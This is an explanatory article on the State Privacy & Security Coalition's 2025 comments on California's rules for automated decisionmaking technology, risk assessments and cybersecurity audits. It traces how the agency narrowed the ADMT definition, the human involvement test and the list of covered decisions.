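# The State Privacy &amp; Security Coalition's comments on California's automated decisionmaking rules

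## The coalition, the rulemaking and what the coalition filed

The State Privacy & Security Coalition (SPSC) is an American industry group that lobbies on state privacy, security and AI law. In 2025 it asked the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), to narrow a large package of new rules. Part of the package covered automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that makes decisions about people, such as a tool that rejects job applications before a manager reads them. The rest mainly covered risk assessments, in which a business weighs the privacy risks of using personal information against the benefits, and yearly cybersecurity audits. The agency proposed the rules in November 2024, cut them back in May 2025 and completed them that September.

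Many business groups wanted cuts, often the same ones, and sometimes asked for them in nearly the same words. Any account of SPSC's part therefore depends on which documents it signed and when.

### Who SPSC is

In *Comments on Revised CCPA Regulations* (2025), a letter to the agency dated 2 June, the State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC) counted six trade associations and more than 30 companies as members. Their sectors were health care, payment cards, cars, retail, telecommunications and technology. More than a year earlier, SPSC's *H.121* (2024), a letter to a Vermont House committee about a general privacy bill, gave the same totals and listed the same sectors except health care. Neither description names the companies.

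SPSC works in all 50 states and says it approaches new laws from "a compliance orientation", meaning that it wants rules its members can carry out in practice. Wisconsin's lobbying register lists it as *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc*, a "multi-industry group" that offers policymakers expertise. In Vermont, the group opposed the draft before the committee but said that it had worked cooperatively on earlier Vermont laws and that comprehensive privacy laws can give consumers more control. It took a similar approach in California, accepting the aim of the rules but objecting to much of the text.

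The name of SPSC's counsel, Andrew Kingman, recurs on its filings. He submitted the Vermont letter and signed for SPSC on the February 2025 joint letter that the California Chamber of Commerce published (CalChamber, 2025).

### What the agency had to regulate

California's legislature passed the CCPA in 2018. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that amended the act and created the agency. The disputed rules are based on two paragraphs of the amended act, both in section 1798.185 of the Civil Code.

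Paragraph (a)(14) covers businesses whose handling of personal information presents "significant risk" to consumers' privacy or security. The agency must require them to conduct annual cybersecurity audits, and it must define the scope of the audits and a process to keep them thorough and independent. It must also require these businesses to submit regular risk assessments that state whether they are processing sensitive personal information and weigh the benefits of the processing against its risks. The goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits.

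Paragraph (a)(15) requires the agency to issue rules on "access and opt-out rights" regarding a business's use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), "including profiling", which means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person. A consumer with an access right can ask how a business used the technology. The answer must include meaningful information about the logic involved and a description of the likely outcome for that consumer. An opt-out right lets the consumer refuse the technology's use.

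The act does not define ADMT. The paragraph does not address whether a decision still counts as automated when a person takes part in it, or mention the notice before use that the agency's drafts also required. SPSC read these omissions as limits on the agency's power. The agency disagreed. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, the part of its final statement of reasons that answers the second round of comments, it pointed out that the CCPA also lets it adopt further regulations as necessary to advance the act's purposes. Neither reading is unreasonable, and the disagreement underlies nearly every objection SPSC made to the ADMT rules.

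### The timetable

The rulemaking took more than two and a half years. Most of these dates come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, its official record of the proceeding. The date and result of the May 2025 vote come from the agency's announcement, reprinted in Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Opens Formal Comment Period on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025).

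| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February to 27 March 2023 | The agency takes preliminary comments, before any formal proposal |
| May 2024 | Agency staff hold three public sessions on draft rules |
| 22 November 2024 | The agency formally proposes the rules, with comments due by 14 January 2025 |
| 13 January 2025 | The agency gives notice of a longer comment period, to 19 February, and a second hearing |
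| 1 May 2025 | The board votes unanimously for a narrower text |
| 9 May to 2 June 2025 | The agency takes comments on the narrower text |
| 24 July 2025 | The board adopts the rules |
| 22 September 2025 | The state's Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| 1 January 2026 | The rules take effect |

Businesses have a further year, until 1 January 2027, to comply with the ADMT requirements.

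California's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to summarize and answer the objections it receives during a formal comment period. The agency does not have to do the same for written or spoken comments made earlier, during the informal stage.

### Before 2025

SPSC wrote to the agency in November 2022 about an earlier set of CCPA rules. A few months later, the agency called for preliminary comments on the new subjects, but SPSC seems to have filed nothing on these rules in 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking* lists 53 on-time comments and six late ones, and SPSC's name is on none of them.

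SPSC could have signed a 2023 letter without appearing in the index, because five of the entries are group letters that the agency listed under the first organization followed by "et al." Ten of the 18 groups that later signed the joint letter alongside SPSC filed under their own names in 2023, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. From the index, SPSC appears to have joined this proceeding later than many of its allies.

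The written record for late 2023 and 2024 is vaguer. In the joint letter, CalChamber and the other signatories recalled that companies and trade associations had repeatedly raised concerns at board meetings "throughout the past year". The signatories did not name the speakers, so it is unclear from this account whether SPSC was one of them.

In 2023, the coalition and the Software & Information Industry Association wrote in opposition to AB 331, a California bill on automated decision tools. Lawmakers returned to the subject with AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. NAPEO, a trade association of firms that run payroll and human resources for smaller employers, said in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025) that both later bills shared many provisions with the agency's rules: advance notice, impact assessments and opt-out rights.

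SPSC's June 2025 letter urged the agency to hold back on ADMT partly because the subject was under "active legislative consideration". Because SPSC had opposed AB 331, it would be a mistake to read this request as support for regulating the same tools by statute. The two positions are consistent, since a group can want elected legislators to decide a question and still oppose the bill they are considering.

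### The joint letter of 19 February 2025

On the last day of the extended comment period, 19 trade groups and coalitions, including SPSC and CalChamber, sent the agency a joint letter. The others included groups representing California's retailers, restaurants, bankers, food producers and broadband companies, and the national associations for advertisers, carmakers, video game companies, and computer and communications firms. The signatories said they spoke for hundreds of companies.

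The signatories asked the agency to "significantly narrow the scope" of the rules. They explained that, although many of them were also filing separate comments, they were taking "the extraordinary step" of a joint letter because they saw the draft as an "existential threat to California's business environment". Much of their case rested on cost, which they put in the tens of billions of dollars, well above the agency's own estimate.

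They also questioned the agency's authority. They argued that it was unclear whether the agency could regulate ADMT that is not high-risk or does not affect privacy, or create legal concepts absent from the CCPA, such as "artificial intelligence" and "behavioral advertising". The November 2024 draft used the latter term for ads targeted based on a person's activity, including activity on the advertiser's own site. On cybersecurity, they objected that the draft listed particular controls, whereas security teams start from the risks a company faces. They also doubted that agency staff could use yearly audit submissions from tens of thousands of companies. The letter was meant to show how broad the opposition was. It proposes no wording and leaves the detailed requests to each group's own filing.

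The signatories criticized the process most sharply. They wrote that their earlier input had had "virtually no impact" on the draft. Someone had assured them at the last board meeting that changes would be easiest to make in the formal stage. They doubted this because the drafts had changed so little, and complained that they were "running out of ways to make clear" their position.

This is a slightly overstated description of the past. The agency's December 2023 draft covered technology that "facilitates" human decisionmaking, and by November 2024 the agency had changed this to "substantially facilitates". The change narrowed the coverage slightly but kept the concepts the signatories objected to. Their prediction was less accurate. Less than three months later, the agency published a much shorter set of obligations and deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, one of the two definitions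 they had singled out. The agency maintains that it had listened all along, citing "robust preliminary rulemaking activities with a wide variety of stakeholders", but the signatories' complaint was about the text, not about whether the agency had held sessions.

A second coalition had gone further a month earlier. In a letter dated 13 January (Leroe-Muñoz, 2025, *Comments*), almost 40 chambers of commerce and business associations, led by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, asked the agency to withdraw the rules altogether and work with the governor and the legislature instead. They also made the process complaint more strongly, writing that the agency had not taken on board "any of the feedback provided". The Leadership Group and the California Restaurant Association signed both letters. SPSC signed only the February one, so it did not join the demand for complete withdrawal.

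### SPSC's own letters

SPSC also sent its own letter in February 2025, separate from that month's joint letter. In June, SPSC described its new letter as a follow-up to "our February 2025 letter" and recalled two arguments from February that do not appear in the joint letter. The first was that the definition of profiling was so broad that it covered tools for employee training and feedback. The second was that notices before use would duplicate what consumers could already learn through access requests. The "existential threat" language comes only from the joint letter.

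The June letter is the fullest statement of what SPSC wanted. It is at least ten pages long, with more than half of them on ADMT, and its tone is very different from February's. SPSC thanked the agency in every part for particular changes, then argued that the rules still cost businesses too much for what consumers would gain.

On cybersecurity audits, SPSC asked the agency to:

- accept the reasonable use of recognized security frameworks as presumptive compliance;
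- require a full audit every three years, with narrower reviews in between;
- treat compliance as proof of reasonable care, which would protect a business from consumers' lawsuits after a data breach.

On risk assessments, the coalition wanted businesses to be allowed to reuse those written for other jurisdictions if they were "reasonably similar in scope and effect". It also asked for express protection of legally privileged material, for yearly reporting to be limited to high-risk activities, and for the removal of every reference to training, as opposed to using, automated decisionmaking technology.

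SPSC's first preference was for the agency to postpone the ADMT rules, and it quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's letter of 23 April 2025, which had warned the agency against "venturing into areas beyond its mandate". If the agency went ahead anyway, SPSC wanted the definition of ADMT limited to decisions made solely by automated means. It also proposed smaller edits, some replacing a single word: a shorter list of significant decisions (the ones that bring the ADMT rules into play), no separate category for sensitive locations, notices only where a consumer has access or opt-out rights, and more freedom in how businesses design an opt-out. The letter is easy to misread because the agency can make a partial concession that matches one of SPSC's fallback positions while refusing its first request.

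The agency evidently read the letter. It identifies comments by number in its answers to the second round, and its summary of comment 159 almost exactly repeats SPSC's phrase about "active legislative consideration and executive policy development". Comment 160 includes SPSC's proposal to replace "relevant" with "necessary" in the test for human involvement. Only the wording links these comments to SPSC, and it is weak evidence for comment 160, which the agency grouped with 11 other comments under one summary.

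The June filings share language elsewhere too. SPSC proposed a three-part timetable for risk assessments, with different rules for existing processing, new processing and material changes, all tied to 31 December 2027. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter of the same day contains the same three parts, date and 45-day limit for updates. Either group could have drafted the proposal, or both could have taken it from a third party.

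## What counts as automated decisionmaking technology

The ADMT rules apply only to software that meets their definition of ADMT. A company using other software does not have to give consumers notice before use, an opt-out or an explanation under those rules. A narrower definition was therefore one of the most valuable changes SPSC and its allies could get, and the agency narrowed it substantially between December 2023 and May 2025.

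### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered any software or process that used computation on personal information to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking", even if the computation was only one part of a larger system. The draft set no minimum for how much the technology had to help. Read literally, it covered much ordinary office software, although the duties applied only to certain uses.

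The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) counted technology as ADMT if a business used it to "execute a decision", "replace human decisionmaking" or "substantially facilitate" it. Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor". The agency gave the example of a score that a reviewer treats as "a primary factor", but did not explain whether that means the same as a key factor. The draft also listed tools that were not ADMT, including firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they did none of the three things in the definition.

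The final definition is much shorter and, apart from one late addition on profiling, dates from the May 2025 draft. ADMT is now technology that uses computation on personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it removed "execute a decision" because the phrase duplicated "replace human decisionmaking", and changed "facilitate" to "replace" to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time".

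Human involvement has its own test. The human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All of these conditions must be met, so a manager fails the test if they either don't understand the software's scores or have to follow them.

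The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted a sentence explaining that "technology" includes machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI to claim an exemption. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that meets its terms, including AI. That seems right, since the shorter text has no exception for AI.

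### One promotion under three definitions

Suppose a company's software uses sales figures and attendance records to score junior employees on their suitability for promotion. Promotion is an employment decision that the rules cover, but whether the software is ADMT depends on what the manager does with the score.

| Use of the score | December 2023 | November 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
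| The software promotes the top scorer and nobody checks | ADMT | ADMT | ADMT |
| The manager approves the top scorer without looking at anything else | ADMT | ADMT | ADMT |
| The manager understands the score, studies the whole file and can depart from the score, but gives it the most weight | ADMT | ADMT | Not ADMT |
| The manager does the same, but the score is a minor item in the file | ADMT | Not ADMT | Not ADMT |

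The May 2025 change matters most to the employee in the third row. The manager could agree with the software every time and the company would still be outside the ADMT rules, as long as the manager did the analysis. In the second row, the rules apply despite the manager's signature.

The November 2024 draft gave two promotion examples of its own, both involving a spreadsheet. In the first, a business runs a regression, a statistical method for finding which characteristics go with an outcome, on personal information about its best managers. It then looks for the same characteristics among junior employees to identify whom to promote. The agency counted this as ADMT because the spreadsheet was replacing human decisionmaking. In the second, a manager enters the evaluation scores that junior employees received from their managers and colleagues, the spreadsheet calculates a final score for each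 employee, and the manager uses those final scores to decide on promotions. The agency did not count this as ADMT because the spreadsheet served "merely to organize human decisionmakers' evaluations".

The contrast has a sensible basis, since the regression produces the standard for promotion, while the software in the second example only adds up judgments people have already made about each employee. But the second example conflicts with the agency's explanation of "substantially facilitate", because a total that a manager uses to choose whom to promote looks very much like a score used as a primary factor.

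A business commenter raised this conflict in a legal letter, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published with the comments on that draft. The commenter complained that the agency seemed to separate "generating" a score from "calculating" one without explaining the difference. The commenter also pointed out that anyone can work out a regression on a four-function calculator or by hand, so it made little sense to exclude calculators and include regressions. This second complaint is weaker because the draft classified a tool by what the business used it for, and a business can also use a calculator to replace someone's judgment.

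The agency deleted both examples in May 2025 as "unnecessary at this time". This removed a useful assurance for businesses that total scores. A manager might promote whoever has the highest total and consider nothing else. Colleagues supplied the evaluations, but the test in the final rules concerns the person who reviews the output, and a spreadsheet loses its exclusion when it replaces human decisionmaking. The agency might well still treat this as outside the definition, but the text no longer contains an example showing this.

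### The argument from the word "automated"

SPSC's June 2025 letter asked the agency to limit ADMT to decisions made solely by automated means. The agency's summary of comment 159, apparently SPSC's, adds that the agency should not regulate tools that still involve people. The fullest legal case for this position is in the business commenter's letter about spreadsheets and calculators. Nothing in that letter connects it with SPSC. Its reasoning, which addressed the November 2024 draft, goes like this:

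1. The statute lets the agency regulate "automated decisionmaking technology", and a regulation may not enlarge the statute behind it.
2. Automated decisionmaking means decisionmaking without a person. The phrase comes from European privacy law, where it refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and dictionaries define "automated" in terms of working without human control.
3. Software that carries out or informs a person's decision does not itself make the decision.
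4. "Execute" and "substantially facilitate" therefore exceed the statute, and only "replace" stays within it.

The coalition accepted that the agency could regulate a college's algorithm that predicts applicants' performance and admits students without human input. For "execute", it gave the contrasting example of a law firm that decides to pay a bonus to associates who work above a certain number of hours. It argued that a program that finds and notifies those associates only carries out the firm's decision. For "substantially facilitate", it described a business that consults a review site's algorithm before choosing a plumber, which it said nobody would ordinarily call an automated decision.

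The law firm example is a good one, and the California Privacy Protection Agency never fully addressed it. The agency explained that "execute" duplicated "replace", implying that removing the word changed nothing, but the commenter had argued that the two differ. In a group of nine comments in June 2025, commenters warned that the revised definition might still cover routine tools, including ones that determine eligibility for bonuses. The agency answered that the requirements apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. That leaves it unclear whether someone who sets a rule in advance is involved in each later decision, though they probably aren't, since the test requires a person to review the output.

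The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is also the most doubtful. To support it, the coalition cited British guidance, Brazilian law and the laws of 11 American states that confine the opt-out to "solely" automated decisions. But the European provision contains the word "solely", which California's lacks. Elsewhere in the letter, the coalition argued that Proposition 24's omission of the European law's focus on "significant" decisions was evidence that voters did not want it. The same reasoning would favor the agency if applied to the omission of "solely".

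In reply to a commenter who thought that even "substantially replace" went too far, the agency noted that the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisionmaking and expressly includes profiling. A business can profile people without making any final decision, so the mention of profiling makes the narrow reading harder to defend. In EPIC's *Comments to the CPPA on Proposed Regulations*, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and the Consumer Federation of America also said that the agency's authority was clear. Still, the word "automated" has to exclude something, and the December 2023 draft excluded very little.

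Alastair Mactaggart, the main advocate for Proposition 24 and by then a member of the agency's board, was an unusually good source for the business side. The coalition's letter quotes him telling the board in November 2024 that the definition described "how humans have used computers for 30 or 40 years". He wanted no opt-out where a person was materially involved in the decision. A drafter's remarks four years after a vote are weak evidence of what voters meant, but these show that the objection had support inside the agency.

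Other critics disagreed on the remedy. The trade association NetChoice (2025) called the November 2024 text "a catastrophically unsophisticated definition". CalChamber (2025) wanted to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* was milder, recommending that the agency clarify "substantially facilitate" to give businesses more certainty and focus the rules on the riskiest uses.

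The California Privacy Protection Agency gave the business groups much of what they wanted when it narrowed the definition, but it did not accept their argument that the statute gave it no power to include "substantially facilitate." It said the change would simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to other jurisdictions' laws, and that it might revisit the definition later. If it does, the unresolved dispute over the word "automated" will resume.

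### Reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends

Consumer and worker groups made the opposite objection. They thought a person's presence often makes little difference because people tend to trust what a machine tells them, which is known as automation bias. The agency had relied on a similar concern when it originally included the words "substantially facilitate". It said harms can arise when human decisionmakers "significantly rely upon" the technology, according to a comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that quoted its reasoning (CDT 2025). The final text leaves out many of those cases, but the agency did not withdraw its earlier reason. It describes decisions without human involvement as "a higher-risk use", which is consistent with other uses carrying risk too.

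The groups also worried about who would decide whether a tool was covered. CDT pointed to New York City, where disclosure depends on whether a system substantially assists or replaces an employer's decisionmaking. Employers there make that judgment themselves, so only the few who admit to such use disclose anything. CDT was criticizing the broader November 2024 draft, under which an employer could have avoided the rules by deciding that a score was not a key factor. Consumer Reports shared this concern about "key factor", since businesses have a strong incentive to read the rules narrowly, and regretted that the May 2025 draft reduced the scope much further. In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* (2025), a group of organizations and individuals wrote that they were "deeply disappointed" by the weakening of the rules.

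A glance at a decision would not satisfy the test for human involvement. Seven comments in the second round were therefore wrong, taken literally, to warn that companies could now escape the rules if a person had "even glancing involvement" in a decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency made this point, calling the test a "clear performance-based standard" and insisting that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage".

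That answer is sufficient as a statement of the law, because a company that wrongly treats its software as outside the definition breaks the rules. But the violation could be hard to detect. The company makes the first judgment on whether its reviewers do enough, and an employee who receives no notice may never suspect that a score played a part in the decision.

Another group of three comments asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority, and that they consider a thorough description of the technology's logic from its developer. The agency refused to change the text but explained that a reviewer who must analyze the output must also devote "the necessary time and resources" to doing so. This reading helps anyone challenging a company whose managers approve hundreds of scores an hour, but it would be safer in the regulation itself. The agency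 also set no limit on how many decisions one person may review.

None of this addresses a reviewer who studies the file carefully and still defers too much to the score. On bias, the agency replied that existing laws already prohibit unlawful discrimination, including through ADMT, but a score can be badly wrong without being unlawfully discriminatory.

In an earlier letter against AB 331, SPSC and the Software & Information Industry Association wrote that problems of bias and discrimination exist "whether the decision is human-made from start to finish" or involves new technology (SIIA, 2023). They were arguing for precision in regulating a technology that might reduce bias. But if the harm can occur either way, human involvement in a decision is a poor guide to whether the person affected needs protection. SPSC could still raise the separate objection that a privacy agency should not regulate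 that harm.

### The dispute over the human involvement test

Several groups that had criticized the November 2024 definition welcomed the new one. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, had asked for a narrower definition and commended the California Privacy Protection Agency for the change. In a letter published by the agency, the software trade group BSA urged it to keep the new definition.

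SPSC wanted the definition narrowed further, to "solely" automated decisions. The May 2025 draft already covered only decisions made without human involvement, but under the agency's test, a person had to understand the output and analyze it to count as involved. If the rule said only "solely", a company could argue that any human step took a decision outside it.

SPSC proposed changing "relevant" to "necessary", so that a reviewer would have had to consider only the other information necessary to the decision. That would have given companies more room to decide that a score and a name were enough. The California Privacy Protection Agency responded to this suggestion as part of a group of 12 comments. According to its summary, the commenters feared that businesses would apply "relevant" inconsistently and that reviewing all relevant information might be impossible. The agency kept the word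 but said that a reviewer does not have to examine "all" information, which largely resolves the reasonable concern about how much a reviewer would have to read.

The same group of comments included a much larger request, under which a reviewer would only have needed to be equipped to analyze outputs "when appropriate", without reviewing each result. The agency rejected this too. If it had agreed, the consumer groups' fears would have been largely justified, because a company could have kept a trained manager available, let the software decide most cases and still claimed human involvement.

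Businesses got one late change to the definition. The draft stated that ADMT "includes profiling", and six comments objected that this might cover profiling that led to no decision, such as software that analyzes workers' behavior. SPSC had made a similar complaint in February about training and feedback tools. The agency disagreed with the six comments, saying that the rules were already clear, but then specified that ADMT includes only profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. This is almost exactly the wording the comments had proposed. A tool that only gives an employee feedback is therefore not ADMT, but it becomes ADMT if the company uses its ratings to decide promotions without a proper human review.

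## Which decisions and uses the rules cover

A company that uses software meeting the definition of ADMT has duties to consumers under the ADMT rules only when it puts the software to a use that the rules list. The November 2024 draft listed three kinds of use, and the final rules list one. This cut mattered more to advertisers than the narrower definition did, because no person reviews each ad before a website shows it.

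### Three triggers in the November 2024 draft

The November 2024 draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), imposed duties on a business that used ADMT for:

- a significant decision, meaning one that resulted in "access to, or the provision or denial of" listed things such as housing, jobs or medicine;
- extensive profiling, which meant systematic observation of workers, students and applicants, systematic observation of publicly accessible places such as shops and parks, or profiling for behavioral advertising;
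- training, which meant processing personal information to train ADMT capable of making significant decisions, identifying individuals, analyzing bodies or facial expressions, or generating deepfakes.

Training a large language model required a risk assessment but did not by itself bring in the ADMT duties.

Before one of these uses, a business had to give consumers a notice explaining the purpose of the use and, in most cases, the software's logic and intended output. Consumers could then opt out. If the processing had already begun, the business had to stop it within 15 business days. Consumers could also ask what the software had produced about them and how the business had used that output, unless the business was only training the software.

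The draft let a business refuse a consumer's opt-out from a significant decision if the consumer could appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer could also refuse an applicant's opt-out if it used the software only to assess ability to do the job and had checked it for accuracy and discrimination. But the draft required an opt-out "in all circumstances" for behavioral advertising and training. A shopper looking at shoe ads would therefore have had a firmer right to refuse the software than a job applicant. That difference is hard to justify by risk, although a shop can do without profiling more easily than an employer can do without assessing applicants.

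### The list of significant decisions

In the final rules, the ADMT duties apply only to significant decisions, and the list of those decisions is shorter than before. The California Privacy Protection Agency gave much the same reason for most of the cuts, saying it made them to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

| Item | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Access to" a listed item | Covered | Deleted, leaving provision or denial |
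| Financial or lending services | Covered | Covered, with a definition |
| Housing | Covered | Covered, except decisions based solely on vacancy and payment |
| Insurance | Covered | Deleted |
| Education (admission, credentials, suspension, expulsion) | Covered | Covered |
| Criminal justice, such as bail bonds | Covered | Deleted |
| Hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination | Covered | Covered |
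| Allocation of work | Covered for employees and contractors | Covered for employees only |
| Healthcare services | Covered | Covered, with a definition |
| Essential goods or services, such as groceries and fuel | Covered | Deleted |
| Advertising | Not mentioned in the definition | Expressly excluded |

The rules cover fewer lending and housing decisions than the lending and housing rows suggest. At the board's meeting of 4 April 2025, general counsel Philip Laird explained that credit card applications and bank accounts almost entirely involve information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The CCPA exempts that information. It also exempts a housing decision based on a consumer report if the report complies with federal credit reporting law. These exemptions come from the statute, so they limit the draft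 and final rules equally.

The housing exception seems to have started with a question at the same meeting. Board member Jeffrey Worthe asked whether the hotel he had stayed in the night before counted as housing. Mactaggart, the Proposition 24 advocate on the board, added that turning someone away from a full hotel should not count as a significant decision. The final text addresses both points.

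The change on allocating work is more contentious. Mactaggart cited a company's comment that it had handled 660 million work assignments in California in the previous year. He said the draft would have made each one a significant decision, along with each decision not to give the work to somebody else. That number exaggerates the burden, because the California Privacy Protection Agency had allowed a business to give a contractor one notice covering the regular use of software to allocate work, instead of a notice for every job. A business could also answer access requests with a summary once it had used the software on someone more than four times in a year, and it could refuse the opt-out if it had tested the software and put safeguards in place.

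An independent driver now has no ADMT rights over software that decides who gets each ride. The rules still appear to cover software that sets the driver's pay or ends the contract without human involvement. This distinction is awkward because the number of rides also determines what a driver earns.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also adjusted the duties. A business may combine the notice before use with the notice it already gives when collecting personal information, and may leave out trade secrets. The agency dropped a requirement that businesses tell people about their right of access after making certain decisions against them. One change made the rules stricter for businesses by removing a separate exception that had let them refuse an opt-out for security, fraud prevention or safety.

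### Profiling, advertising and training

Extensive profiling and training no longer trigger any ADMT duties. Some monitoring of workers and students and some training still require a risk assessment, but behavioral advertising by itself does not. The agency deleted its definition of behavioral advertising along with the provisions that used it.

Deleting the definition of artificial intelligence had much less effect, because the three ADMT triggers depended on the definition of ADMT, which can still cover AI. Worthe had counted 17 uses of the term in the draft and joked that the board should remove them all.

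Suppose an online shoe shop records what each customer buys. Its software sorts customers into groups, such as runners and hikers, and shows each group different ads on the shop's own site.

The November 2024 draft's definition of behavioral advertising included ads based on activity on a business's own site, so it covered a shop that used software to group its customers by what they did on its site and target ads to them. The shop would have had to notify customers before profiling them and let any of them opt out. A customer who asked would have been told which group the software had put them in and how it chose that group. The shop could still have advertised socks to someone who was looking at running shoes at that moment, as long as it didn't use the information to build a profile or pass it to a third party.

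Under the final rules, the shop has none of these duties. Profiling for ads does not trigger them, and a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". If the shop shares its purchase records with another company to target ads on other sites, customers can use the CCPA's existing right to opt out of that sharing. They have no ADMT right to stop the shop from sorting them for its own ads. This holds even if the software sorts people by signs of pregnancy or debt, although the CCPA's separate protections for sensitive personal information can apply to health information.

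Mactaggart thought the draft reached even further into advertising. In April, he asked the board whether a website that showed an ad for a hospital or a grocery coupon to one person but not to another had denied the second person an opportunity. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, replied that he misunderstood how the rules worked, and pointed out that they did not cover contextual ads, which depend on what someone is viewing at the time.

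Urban was right about behavioral advertising, but that did not fully answer Mactaggart. The exception for contextual ads was in the definition of behavioral advertising, and he was worried about the definition of significant decision, which included "access to" essential goods such as groceries. Nothing in that definition ruled out the reading that a coupon results in access to groceries, though that reading is a stretch. The agency resolved his objection by deleting "access to" and essential goods from the definition and excluding advertising by name. Those edits would have been enough even if the agency had kept an opt-out for behavioral advertising.

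### Whether the agency could regulate these uses

In February 2025, CalChamber, SPSC and their allies questioned whether the agency could regulate ADMT "that is not high-risk or does not affect privacy", or create terms that are not in the CCPA. These objections are separate and vary in strength.

The high-risk limit has little support in the CCPA's text. Proposition 24's drafters used the words "significant risk" in the paragraph on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, but not in the next one, on ADMT.

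The privacy objection is harder to answer because it depends on what privacy is. Mactaggart told the board in April that the CCPA was "a privacy statute, not an AI regulation statute". He saw the risk in where information goes. In his example, a mapping company has to know that a customer is driving to a reproductive health clinic, and the customer knows that it does, but harm comes if the company sells the information. Urban answered that using personal information to make decisions that violate civil rights is also a privacy issue, and said that many courts agree.

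The statute supports Urban on this point. Its access right covers a decision's logic and likely outcome, which concern how a business uses information and matter even if the information never leaves the business. Mactaggart himself said that "privacy is the wrong word for privacy", since the use of people's information is a fundamental question for democracy, but he did not think this justified regulating most automated processing.

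The objection to new terms is weaker than it seems. The California Privacy Protection Agency has to define ADMT, and it can hardly do so using only words already in the act. The test should be whether the agency has power over the activity each term describes. There is a good argument that it does for behavioral advertising, because the draft defined profiling to include predicting someone's "personal preferences" and "interests", and much targeted advertising relies on such predictions. Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, told the board that the agency had authority over this profiling and that whether to use that authority was a policy choice.

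Mactaggart replied that the drafters of Proposition 24 wrote it specifically to let businesses advertise to their own customers, and instead gave consumers a right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their information. If the act already has a scheme for advertising, a general reference to profiling is a weak basis for adding a second one. But the draft gave consumers a right to refuse profiling and did not ban these ads. Mactaggart also apologized to the board for supporting the behavioral advertising trigger at an earlier meeting, when he had confused the term with "cross-context" behavioral advertising, which uses people's activity across different businesses.

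The joint letter told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the term "artificial intelligence" did not exist in the CCPA as amended by Proposition 24. This was slightly out of date. As the agency notes, a further amendment, in effect from 1 January 2025, seven weeks before the letter, made clear that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That amendment did not tell the agency to regulate AI, so the signatories could still have argued that it lacked a mandate to do so.

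Urban disagreed with the comments on authority and told the board that its job was to decide how far to use its powers. The agency removed the disputed triggers on that basis and says it may revisit the definition of significant decision in future rules.

### The meeting of 4 April 2025

By April the agency had received 630 submissions on the draft. Staff attributed about 430 of them to a letter-writing campaign by consumers who supported the ADMT rules, about 165 to industry and trade groups, and 13 to civil society organizations. Industry and small businesses strongly opposed the behavioral advertising trigger, while consumer groups supported it, particularly the opt-out.

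Mactaggart had told the board in November 2024 that the ADMT definition described ordinary computer use. He now said the comments showed the situation was worse than he had thought. He moved to pause work on the rules while staff wrote a public report on the likely lawsuits, including claims that pre-use notices were compelled speech and that the rules exceeded the statute. He called the proposed regulation of advertising "a blowtorch". Worthe was willing to drop ADMT from the package for now. Urban warned that the CCPA requires the agency to write rules on these subjects, so dropping ADMT would create a new legal risk.

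The board set the motion aside and went through the issues that staff had prepared. It agreed to remove behavioral advertising, delete most of the disputed items from the list of significant decisions and remove the references to artificial intelligence from the training trigger. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the agency had "seemed poised to move forward" with far-reaching rules but instead told its staff to make a long list of cuts. The approval was conditional, according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the board left the final decision to its next meeting.

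Governor Newsom's letter warning the agency about its mandate is dated 23 April, 19 days after the board decided to remove behavioral advertising and make the main cuts to the list, so it cannot explain those decisions. It could have influenced the later changes. On 4 April the board had only asked for more information about profiling at work and in public places, and had agreed to keep the training trigger for businesses that were using the technology for the listed purposes, planned to, or let others do so. By 9 May, the agency had removed all of these from the ADMT duties. The governor's influence is uncertain because the board was already moving in that direction.

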